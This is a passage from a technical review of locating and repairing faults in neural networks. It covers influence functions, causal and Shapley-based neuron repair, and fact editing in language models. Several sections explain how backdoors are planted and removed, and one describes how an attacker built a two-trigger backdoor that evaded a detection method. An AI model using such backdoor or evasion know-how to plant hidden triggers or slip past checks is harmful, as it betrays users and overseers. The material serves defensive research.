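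They also argue that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. Training on harmless and on harmful data moved Llama2's weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This is a good reason not to locate a fault by the size of the shifts, but it isn't an objection to the formula for the test loss, which also takes their direction into account. In the two-weight example, moving a by 0.1 changes the test loss by 0.2, while moving b by the same distance changes it by 0.05.

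*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026) reported a stricter test. The researchers trained pairs of small language models from scratch, on up to 5.6 billion words and word fragments. One model in each pair saw all the data, while the other saw none of the sentences containing a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. The researchers kept only the questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not, so the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

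The results depended strongly on the pattern. For "there are" sentences with words such as "few" and "all", up to 86% of the top ten training examples came from the removed set. The best figure was 51% both for questions such as "Which girls ran?" and for words such as "anymore" that need a negative context. It was 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and for facts it was 35% in one body of text and 26% in another. A standard search by shared words did better than the influence functions on reflexives, matched them on the questions and did worse on the rest. These figures use pairs of correct and incorrect sentences and rank the training data by the difference in influence. A user investigating a real error may not have such a pair. Without one, the results were similar in three of the five settings, but reflexives and words such as "anymore" needed the comparison between the two sentences.

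Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Removing all supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points, so the models had evidently learned many facts from other evidence too. Even perfect influence estimates might therefore attribute a fact to many sentences.

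Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC did best on all the grammatical patterns and that the method that ignored the Hessian was consistently the weakest. They found no clear benefit from the extra correction in EK-FAC. Their results suggest that curvature information can help in language models, whereas Li and colleagues got similar results with and without it. Both findings may hold, because Sindlinger and colleagues tested much smaller models, trained in full.

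*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment by Adam and colleagues on a transformer that had learned two kinds of modular arithmetic. The influence scores reflected which of the network's two circuits each example relied on. If this also holds in larger networks, the training examples that most influenced an error could indicate which circuit the network used, and researchers could then test that circuit by intervening on it.

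### Replacing the inverse Hessian

Two recent approaches avoid inverting the Hessian. One differentiates through all of training, as *MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes. With the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, training always produces the same network, so giving one example slightly less weight has one definite effect. If every training step is smooth, the method computes this effect exactly. In practice, its validity depends on the training recipe, and someone who has only the finished network cannot use it. The computed effect is a sum of contributions from individual training steps, which could show when the example had its effect but not which weights it affected.

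The other approach samples many slightly different settings of the weights. Kreer and colleagues developed Bayesian influence functions for individual trained networks. The method starts at the trained weights and takes random steps that favour low loss, with a pull back towards the start. At each setting, it computes the loss on the training example and on the test input. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the example is influential.

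In the two-weight model, the total loss over 100 examples has curvatures of 1,000 and 10. Without the pull towards the start, the sampled values of a and b would have variances of 1/1,000 = 0.001 and 1/10 = 0.1. The covariance of the two losses is then 1 × 2 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.052, which equals the influence function's estimate. The two methods differ when the loss is not quadratic, because sampling also captures the effects of its higher derivatives.

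Kreer and colleagues tested the estimates by retraining an image network with about 2 million weights on random subsets of CIFAR-10. Their sampling method predicted the resulting losses about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than two simpler methods, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. On the largest language models they tried, sampling was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, but they couldn't check its accuracy because retraining those models would have taken too much computation. On a language model with 14 million parameters, where they could check, EK-FAC was more accurate. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling properly in language models.

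A researcher can also sample only chosen weights. By varying one layer at a time, they could measure how much of a training example's influence on an error passes through each layer, without fitting an approximate Hessian. Kreer and colleagues suggest such restrictions only to make comparisons with EK-FAC fairer. To test whether this method locates faults, one could train a network on wrong labels while allowing only one layer to change, then check whether that layer ranks first.

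## Changing neurons to see what happens: causal and Shapley methods, from 2022

If two neurons in the clothing classifier are always active on the same pictures, a hit spectrum gives both the same score, even if only one affects the prediction. A gradient can separate them, but only for very small changes, while an intervention can test a change of any size. A neuron held at a chosen value no longer depends on the picture, so any difference in the output must come from that neuron and not from others that are usually active with it. This removes the confounding that Baah and colleagues described in programs. Since 2022, several repair methods have ranked neurons by intervening on them, or by estimates that need less computation.

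### Fixing one neuron at a time

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced CARE in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*. CARE starts with a number, y, that measures an unwanted behaviour. One such behaviour is a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a network so that any picture containing a certain mark, the trigger, gets a label the attacker chose. For a backdoor, y is the network's score for that label. For unfairness, y is the difference between the network's scores for two people who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as gender.

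CARE fixes one hidden neuron at a value β, runs a sample of inputs and averages the result:

score of a neuron = average of y while the neuron's activation is β

It repeats this for every hidden neuron and selects the top 10%. It then searches for new values for their weights with particle swarm optimisation, as the first version of Arachne did, but starts from the trained weights instead of random ones. The search tries to minimise:

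(1 − α) × unwanted behaviour + α × (1 − accuracy)

The user sets α between 0 and 1, and a higher value protects accuracy more.

One of the networks had 139 neurons and used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It gave men and women the favourable prediction at rates that differed by 1.30 percentage points, above the researchers' limit of 1 point. CARE scored all the hidden neurons in two minutes and selected 13. Changing their weights reduced the gap to 0.70 points but also lowered accuracy from 88% to 86%.

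### Results on unfairness, backdoors and safety rules

In six tests on census, credit and bank data, CARE reduced unfairness by 62% on average. Sun and colleagues count all six as successful repairs, but three of the networks still exceeded the limit of 1 point. The largest remaining gap was 3.74 points, between men and women in the credit data.

The backdoor tests used classifiers for traffic signs, digits and clothing, with a small white square as the trigger. CARE reduced the attack's success rate from over 98% to under 2% in all three, with little change in accuracy. However, the search appears to have scored its candidates on the same test images used to measure the final success rates, so the results may be too favourable.

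To test safety repairs, the researchers used three networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each of which broke a known safety rule. After repair, each network broke its rule on at most 0.65% of 10,000 inputs where it had broken it before, and on none of 10,000 inputs it had handled correctly. Testing on samples cannot prove that a network always obeys its rule.

To test the localisation separately, Sun and colleagues ran the same search on neurons chosen by gradient, on random neurons and on all the weights. These are the averages of their published figures:

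| Weights chosen by | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost in fairness repairs | Backdoor success removed | Safety violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 62% | 1.5 points | 99% | 99.8% |
| Gradient | 74% | 17.8 points | 27% | 36% |
| Random choice | 74% | 11.8 points | 6% | 24% |
| All weights, in the same time | 68% | 20.1 points | 36% | 74% |

CARE's choice of neurons clearly helped with backdoors and safety rules. Changing random neurons reduced unfairness more than changing CARE's did, but it also reduced accuracy much more. A network can become fairer by distinguishing less between people, since one that gives everybody the same answer shows no unfairness. CARE's advantage in the fairness tests was therefore that it preserved accuracy.

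The comparison with gradients changed both the quantity measured and the way of measuring it, so it cannot show how much the intervention itself contributed. CARE's fairness score used the difference between two similar people, while the gradient score used the network's output for the favourable answer. The gradient method may therefore have picked neurons that matter for classifying everyone, which would explain the lost accuracy.

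### The choice of value

The average causal effect, which CARE builds on, compares two interventions, such as giving and withholding a medicine. CARE uses only one, and its definition leaves the value of β open. In an invented example, an attacker has given the clothing classifier a backdoor that makes it answer "bag" when a trigger is present. Neuron A carries the backdoor, with an activation of 0 on ordinary pictures and 5 when the trigger is present. Neuron B has nothing to do with bags, and neuron C makes "bag" less likely. The table gives the average probability of "bag" on ordinary pictures.

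| Neuron | Fixed at 0 | Fixed at 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.01 | −0.17 |

A ranks first when β is 5, but when β is 0, C ranks first and A looks as irrelevant as B. On pictures with the trigger, fixing A at 0 would disable the backdoor and give A the lowest score, even though A is the neuron to repair. Ranking neurons by the size of the difference between two values would put A first. *DeepFault*'s activation threshold has a similar weakness, because the effect of using a single value for the whole network depends on each neuron's arbitrary scale.

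*Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) measures such differences. Its tool, DICE, estimates how activating a neuron changes the amount of discrimination and lists the neurons with the strongest effects in each direction. Those that reduced discrimination had average effects of 4% to 55%, and those that increased it had average effects of 0.6% to 18.3%. DICE then switches off the neuron that increases discrimination most, to make the network fairer.

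A chosen value can also be unnatural. If a neuron's activation is always between 2 and 3, setting it to 0 gives the next layer a combination of activations that never occurred in training, and the resulting errors may reflect that unfamiliar combination more than the neuron's usual role. Using the neuron's average activation is milder, but the average may still be impossible alongside the other activations. If a neuron is at 0 on half the pictures and at 6 on the rest, its average is 3, a value it never takes. Another option is to insert a value recorded on a different real input, as causal tracing does in language models, which is natural for the neuron but may still not fit the rest of the layer.

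Later neurons can also compensate for an intervention. Suppose neuron A has activation 3 and feeds a later neuron C, which computes ReLU(3 − 2A). C is therefore 0, and the output, A + C, is 3. Setting A to 0 raises C to 3 and leaves the output unchanged. This shows that the network can produce the same output without A, but not that A contributed nothing to the original output. Gradient times activation, by contrast, gives A a score of 3. A repair may need both measurements, because switching off a neuron that others can replace will not correct the error.

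CARE also ranks neurons only by their effect on the unwanted behaviour. A neuron that supports both a backdoor and many correct predictions can rank high, and only the later search protects the correct predictions. Arachne and several other methods instead compare negative and positive inputs during localisation.

### Neurons that act together

Changing neurons one at a time assumes that each has an effect by itself. Artificial Brain Stimulation, an earlier method for finding backdoors, relied on this assumption. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that the method raises each neuron's activation to several levels and looks for neurons that push every input towards one label. It then tries to reconstruct the trigger from the suspected neurons and uses the reconstructed trigger to check them.

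An attacker can avoid this test. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020), researchers built a backdoor that responded only to pictures containing both a yellow triangle and a red square. The backdoor needed several active neurons to trigger, and Artificial Brain Stimulation missed it.

The opposite test fails when the neurons are arranged the opposite way. Suppose two neurons are both active on a picture with the trigger and produce an unwanted output of 1. The table shows the effect of changing either one alone.

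| Test | Both neurons needed | Either neuron enough |
|---|---|---|
| Switch one on when both are off | 0 | 1 |
| Switch one off when both are on | −1 | 0 |

A method that only stimulates neurons misses the first arrangement, and one that only switches them off misses the second. Using both tests would find both arrangements but would still miss, for example, a backdoor that needs any two of three neurons, because switching on one neuron is not enough to trigger it and switching off one leaves the two it needs.

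Testing combinations of neurons quickly requires too much computation. In the clothing classifier, setting each of the 100 hidden neurons to one value for each of the 10,000 test pictures takes a million forward passes. Testing every pair takes 49.5 million, and there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of neurons. Backpropagation scores every neuron with only 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes. An intervention can save some computation by reusing the outputs of the layers before the changed neuron, but the total still grows with the number of neurons.

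### Freezing sets of neurons, and probing them

IDNN (2024) looks for the smallest set of neurons that can be frozen to remove an unwanted behaviour. Freezing a neuron holds its output constant whatever the input, without changing any weights. IDNN's developers tested it on five datasets for backdoors, unfairness and poor performance on particular categories.

Freezing neurons makes localisation and repair the same operation. It allows much less freedom than CARE's search for new values, so a successful repair is better evidence that the right neurons were chosen, as Chang and colleagues argued about removing neurons. But there may be more than one smallest set of neurons to freeze. If a backdoor needs two neurons, freezing either one at 0 disables it, so there are two smallest sets, each missing one of the responsible neurons. A practical method also cannot try every set, because there are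 about 75 million ways to choose five of the clothing classifier's 100 hidden neurons.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer method, SHARPEN, and compared IDNN with it and other methods. In five tests on census and credit data, IDNN reduced unfairness by an average of 68% and accuracy by 4.0%, while SHARPEN reduced unfairness by 78% and accuracy by 1.8%. IDNN was more effective on gender in the census data, where it removed 72% of the unfairness and SHARPEN removed 57%.

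INNER, from *Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), uses a probe to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour. A probe is usually a simple model trained to read information from a network's hidden activations. INNER then adjusts the selected neurons so that, as You and colleagues describe it, their features on failures come closer to normal ones.

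A probe can find information in a layer even if no later layer uses it, a weakness that interventions avoid. For example, a probe could detect the backdoor's trigger in a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. The repairs are therefore better evidence for INNER's localisation. Chen and colleagues tested it on backdoors, wrong predictions and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a network. They report that other repair methods also improved when applied to the neurons INNER had found.

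Sun, Chen and colleagues tested INNER against three kinds of backdoor attack on one CIFAR-10 network. It reduced the attacks' success by 82% to 96%, but accuracy fell by as much as 14.5%. On ordinary wrong predictions, You and colleagues found that INNER repaired more than CARE but also broke more correct predictions. They suggest that changing individual neurons may disrupt how neurons work together, which is a risk for all these methods.

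### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to neurons, one starts with all the neurons at a reference value, such as 0, and switches them to their actual values one at a time. A neuron's Shapley value is the change in output when it is switched, averaged over every possible switching order.

In the earlier example, if both neurons are needed, the first to switch on adds 0 and the second adds 1. If either is enough, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each neuron comes first in half the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5 in both cases. Shapley values can therefore find neurons that tests of single neurons miss. But they don't show which kind of repair will work, because the two cases get the same values even though switching off one neuron disables only the backdoor that needs both. They still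 depend on the reference value.

Calculating Shapley values exactly is impractical for networks of any useful size. Even CARE's small census network, with 139 neurons, has about 7 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of neurons. Deep SHAP estimates the values by comparing a network's activations on an input with those on reference inputs. It passes the difference in output backwards through the layers, much as backpropagation does, but replaces the slope of each non-linear function with its average slope between the reference and actual values. Like integrated gradients, it can therefore detect a contribution even when saturation makes the gradient zero.

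Deep SHAP estimates Shapley values without changing each neuron and rerunning the network, and its estimates can be wrong when neurons interact. Suppose two neurons with activations 2 and 1 feed a third that computes ReLU(a + b − 2), and the reference for both is 0. The output is 1, but neither neuron could produce any of it alone, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Deep SHAP divides the output in proportion to the activations and gives them 0.67 and 0.33. It therefore resembles the gradient methods both in how much computation it takes and in needing an intervention to confirm its results.

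### SHARPEN

SHARPEN uses Deep SHAP to rank layers, then neurons. For a backdoor, it needs the faulty network and a clean version from before the attack. It runs both networks on a picture with the trigger and calculates the contribution of every activation, using ordinary pictures as the reference. A layer's score is the average absolute difference between the two networks' contributions. Within the highest-ranked layers, SHARPEN selects the neurons or filters with the largest differences. For a convolutional filter, it can narrow the choice to the weights whose products with their inputs are largest, a measure close to the numerator of Arachne's forward impact.

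Requiring a clean version of the network greatly limits when this comparison is useful. Sun, Chen and colleagues had one because they trained each network normally for 100 epochs, then added the backdoor in ten more. Someone who downloads a network with a backdoor usually has no clean copy, and anyone who has one could use it instead. The comparison also finds where contributions changed, which is not always where the attack changed the weights, because an altered filter in an early layer can change the contributions of untouched neurons all the way to the output.

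SHARPEN repairs the network with CMA-ES, a gradient-free search method. It draws many candidate weight changes from a normal distribution, ranks them and moves the distribution towards the best. It also learns which weights tend to improve the result when they change together, so later candidates vary them jointly. The search is meant to remove the fault while preserving accuracy, keeping activations close to those on benign inputs and limiting the size of the weight changes.

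The table compares SHARPEN with earlier methods on backdoors, averaged over three kinds of attack, and on adversarial examples. The score is the percentage reduction in the attack's success minus the percentage loss of accuracy, so it can exceed 100 if accuracy rises. I-REPAIR chooses weights by gradient, and APRNN calculates a repair by linear programming.

| Fault and network | CARE | INNER | I-REPAIR | APRNN | SHARPEN |
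|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, VGG13 on CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 81.3 | 93.2 | 97.8 |
| Backdoors, ResNet18 on traffic signs | 90.1 | 94.0 | 89.0 | 77.8 | 104.6 |
| Backdoors, VGG16 on ten ImageNet categories | −1.4 | 75.4 | 47.3 | 83.1 | 86.6 |
| Adversarial examples, VGG13 on CIFAR-10 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 85.5 | 68.0 | 94.3 |
| Adversarial examples, ResNet18 on traffic signs | 94.2 | 89.3 | 78.3 | 62.7 | 99.4 |

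SHARPEN has the highest score in every row. Some individual results are weaker than the averages suggest, including an 11.3% loss of accuracy for one attack on VGG16. The comparison also lists a 19.86% gain in accuracy for INNER on one ResNet18 attack, which is impossible from the listed starting accuracy of 86.89%. Either the methods did not all start from the same network or the figure is wrong.

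I-REPAIR removed at least 96% of the attacks' success on VGG13, although accuracy fell by between 4% and 28%. In CARE's experiment, gradient selection removed only 27% on average. The two experiments used different networks and attacks, but they also searched for new weights differently, as I-REPAIR uses gradients for that step too. The poor result for gradients in CARE's experiment may therefore be due in large part to the search that followed the selection.

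Intervening on each neuron can be slow. CARE took 43 and 46 seconds to locate neurons in the two smaller image tasks, but about nine and a half hours for VGG16. SHARPEN took between 4 and 13 seconds. CARE's original tests on image networks covered only the fully connected layers.

Two further experiments support SHARPEN's choice of neurons. Repairing them with RACOS, a different search method, reduced unfairness by 87%, even more than CMA-ES did, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. And when the researchers ran the usual search on other neurons, it removed much less of each fault:

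| Fault | Highest-ranked neurons | Random neurons | Lowest-ranked neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, VGG13 | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial examples, VGG13 | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Unfairness by race, census data | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

This is strong evidence that the choice of neurons matters for the repair. A control with random neurons from the same layers would show how much of the gap comes from choosing the layers and how much from choosing the neurons within them.

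### Backdoors as test cases

Vares and Johnson (2025), in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, list the lack of standard benchmarks, the computation required and the loss of accuracy among the main obstacles to causal repair. The same problems affect CCBR, a 2024 method that extends CARE's approach with counterfactual reasoning. *BDefects4NN* (2024) provides a benchmark for backdoors. It contains 1,654 backdoored networks and labels the infected neurons in each, so researchers can check a ranking of neurons directly instead of judging it by the success of a repair.

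However, backdoors may be unusually easy to locate. An attacker trains the network to connect one distinctive trigger with one label, which can produce a strong effect in a few neurons. By contrast, Vares and Johnson argue that incorrect predictions generally arise from a combination of the network's structure, the input and complex interactions among neurons. The random controls are consistent with this difference. Changing random neurons removed 6% of the backdoors' success but 74% of the unfairness in CARE's experiments, and 0.5% and 36% in SHARPEN's. Part of the difference may come from network size, because the fairness tests used very small networks, in which a random selection covers a larger share of the neurons.

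## Language models: does locating a fact or behaviour help to change it?

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Completing "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Portland" is a failure in the same sense as misreading a shirt. But people also want to change things a model has learned correctly. A fact may have gone out of date since training, or the model may output somebody's telephone number from its training data. In these cases people look for the place that holds the fact rather than for a defect, because no part of the network has malfunctioned.

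The positive and negative inputs change too. A fact can be worded in many ways, so a repair should also work on paraphrases that were not used to make it. It should leave similar facts unchanged. For example, an edit that moves Paris to Italy should not also move Marseille. A habit, such as following "these" with a plural noun or passing an outdated argument in code, affects an even wider range of text.

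Most of this research looks in the feed-forward networks, the part of the transformer that RepTran repairs in image classifiers. The first layer of such a network computes the activations of its neurons. The second layer multiplies each activation a by a list of weights that belongs to that neuron, called its value vector v, and adds up the results:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that a transformer's feed-forward layers work like a memory. A neuron responds to some pattern in the text, and its value vector makes certain next words more likely. If facts are stored this way, one could change a fact by finding a few neurons and rewriting their value vectors.

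### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried this on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words and has 36,864 feed-forward neurons. They scored each neuron with integrated gradients, raising its activation from 0 to its actual value and using the probability of the correct word as the output. If only that neuron changes, its score equals the drop in the correct word's probability when the neuron is set to 0. Chang and colleagues used a version that raises all the neurons of a layer together, so a neuron's score no longer equals the effect of removing that neuron alone.

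A neuron may score highly because of a prompt's grammar or a particular phrase rather than the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore scored neurons on several differently worded prompts for each fact, about nine on average. For each prompt they kept the neurons with at least 20% of the highest score, and then only those that most of the prompts shared. They adjusted how many prompts had to share a neuron until each relation, such as "capital of", averaged between two and five neurons per fact. The overall average of 4.13 largely results from this procedure, so it cannot show that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

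Setting these neurons to 0 lowered the probability of the correct word by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen by activation alone changed it by less than 2%. The knowledge neurons therefore contribute to the answer, but a fall of 29% would only take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which would often leave the answer unchanged. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations, so some of the neurons seem to belong to the relation rather than the single fact.

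Dai and colleagues then edited ten facts for each of 34 relations. They subtracted the vector for the old answer from the value vectors of about four neurons and added eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons. Random neurons that are active on the prompt would have been a better control, because a value vector affects the output only in proportion to its neuron's activation, and a neuron chosen at random may hardly be active.

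They also tried to erase whole relations by setting the value vectors of 20 neurons to zero. For places of birth, this roughly doubled the model's perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the correct words lower probability, while perplexity on other relations rose by 1%. For work locations, the increases were 141% and 10%. The test had no random control.

### Causal tracing and rank-one editing

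Causal tracing looks for a fact by damaging the input and repairing one part of the computation. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran the model three times on each prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, here "Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
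3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the later layers continue from there.

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.90 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run. If restoring one activation raises the corrupted run's probability to 0.50, it recovers half of the lost probability.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring the model's layer 15 state at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the output of feed-forward networks recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token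 of its name. They conjectured that any one of these middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

To test this, they developed ROME, which edits a fact by changing one matrix, the second layer of one feed-forward network. ROME first records the pattern of activations that the subject produces there. It then uses gradient descent to search for an output of that network that would make the model give the new answer. Finally, it adds a correction to the matrix so that the subject's pattern produces the new output, while other patterns produce nearly the same outputs as before. The correction is a rank-one matrix, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

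On 10,000 test facts, ROME installed the desired answer in 99.8% of cases. Ordinary training restricted to one layer did so in 99.6%, so success on the edited sentence is weak evidence that a method has found the right place. Meng and colleagues relied more on testing whether the edit carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts unchanged. They report that ROME did well on both, while other methods did well on one at the expense of the other.

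### Attribution patching

Restoring activations one at a time takes a run of the model for each. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients:

estimated effect = (activation on the other input − activation on this input) × gradient

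Attribution patching uses the same first-order estimate that pruning methods use for removing a neuron, except that it changes the activation to its value on another input instead of to zero. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to the connections between components and recovered known circuits better on average than existing methods.

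Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One occurs when an attention head is saturated, meaning that it already directs nearly all its attention to one word. They correct this by recomputing the attention exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

The other is cancellation. Suppose that a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient estimates the second effect as −5, the total estimate is 0. To reduce this problem, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. They recommend then testing the highest-ranked components by actually patching them. This removes false positives but doesn't recover components ranked too low, so they also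 patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate what they might have missed.

The size of the error varies greatly between tasks. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured it on 14 combinations of model and task. Across these, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. They attribute most of the error to the curved response of the later layers and correct it with second derivatives, much as *Optimal Brain Damage* did for weights. The correction can also be made in several small steps. In the table, the name task is to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence.

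| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

In GPT-2, the attention head with the seventh-largest true effect on the name task ranked 27th by attribution patching and 12th after the correction. The corrections helped much less on factual recall, the task that matters most for editing facts. Both multi-step methods levelled off at nearly the same large error, although following the gradient along the whole path should in principle give the exact effect. Curvature alone therefore probably does not explain the remaining error.

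### Comparing where a fact is with where editing works

Meng and colleagues used tracing results averaged over many facts to choose which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing also predicts the best layer to edit for each fact. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

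For each fact, they edited nine layers separately and measured the tracing effect and the rewrite score at each. The tracing effect was the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers. The rewrite score was the rise in the probability of the new, false answer as a share of the largest possible rise. If an edit raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49 ÷ 0.98 = 0.5.

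If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, rewrite scores should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between them was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the share explained only to 94.8%.

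ROME leaves little variation to explain, because its average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the failure of that one layer. The experiment therefore needed editing methods and tasks that fail more often, and Hase and colleagues tried several. They repeated the analysis with MEMIT and with ordinary training of one layer or five, on five kinds of edit:

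| Edit | Prompt | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | The same | Make the answer from the corrupted run more likely |
| Fact erasure | The same | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | The same | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | The same, with noise added to the subject | Make "Spain" more likely |

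Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left room for tracing to help, but tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The largest gain came with fact forcing, which has little practical use but most resembles tracing. Even for fact forcing, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. The main finding also held for a second model, a second set of facts, a localisation method that sets activations to zero, and scores based on paraphrases and neighbouring facts.

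A simplified example shows how an edit can work even in a layer that did not contribute to the original answer. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Suppose three layers each add 2 to the score for "Seattle", giving 6. Editing any one of them to add 10 to "Paris" will change the answer, and so would the same edit to a layer that had added nothing to "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is consistent with the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it removes the reason for using tracing to choose among them.

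As with RepTran's repairs, a successful edit does not identify a unique location, which weakens the case for both knowledge neurons and causal tracing. Tracing may still be correct, because it finds where activations carry information about a fact during one run, while an edit changes weights. It is also useful for choosing which token to use, since ROME works better with the last token of the subject, where tracing finds the strongest effects, than with other tokens.

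The experiment also did not test the choice of neurons or weights within a layer. ROME can change every weight in a large matrix, which gives it much more freedom than a repair of a few hundred weights. The experiment's result is compatible with those of Arachne and RepTran, where located weights did better than random ones.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues argue that whether localisation helps depends on the method used. When they edited or removed facts by training only the located components, robustness differed starkly between localisation methods. They distinguish other methods from those that choose components mainly by whether they preserve the model's output, a description that fits causal tracing. On this view, Hase and colleagues showed the limits of one family of methods, and testing robustness may reveal differences that a rewrite score hides.

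### What an edit changes

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, doubt that the located neurons hold facts. They applied Dai and colleagues' procedure to grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, they found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". By the standards used for facts, grammatical number was just as localised. Suppressing the neurons shifted the probabilities but seldom changed which word the model preferred.

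Niu and colleagues also proposed two tests for edited facts. The first is whether a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada also gives Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. The second is whether a model that has learned that a dentist treats toothache also outputs that a dentist treats tooth pain. The editing method ROME failed both tests. An earlier evaluation by Yao and colleagues, which Niu and colleagues cite, tested whether facts that follow from an edit also change. For example, if an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the city where they studied should change from Dublin to Boston. Editing methods succeeded on about 90% of simple paraphrases but only about 50% of such consequences.

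Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward networks store "token expression patterns", meaning associations between words, rather than knowledge. The grammar result alone doesn't prove this, since a network could store facts and grammar in similar places. The failed edits are stronger evidence, because they suggest that an edit changes how the model continues certain sentences but leaves much of what depends on the fact unchanged. Alternatively, a model might store the two directions of a relation separately, so correctly locating the neurons for one direction might not be enough for a repair. Either way, a repair rate measured only on the edited sentence and a few paraphrases will be too high.

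### Memorised passages

Exact passages are easier to test than facts, because there is only one correct wording. The two tests by Chang and colleagues, described at the start, compared five ways of choosing neurons:

- The activation score multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector.
- Integrated gradients work much as they do for knowledge neurons.
- Exhaustive removal switches off each neuron in turn and records how much the loss on the passage rises.
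- Slimming, adapted from pruning, multiplies each activation by an adjustable number. Training lowers the loss on the passage together with the sum of these numbers, so only the neurons that the passage needs keep high values.
- Hard Concrete does the same but pushes the numbers towards 0 or 1, since in the test a neuron is either on or off.

The table gives the results for GPT2-XL. In the planting test, 1% of the neurons held the new sentence and each method selected 1%. In the deletion test, the researchers switched off 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the first and measured how accurately the model reproduced the target passage and other memorised passages.

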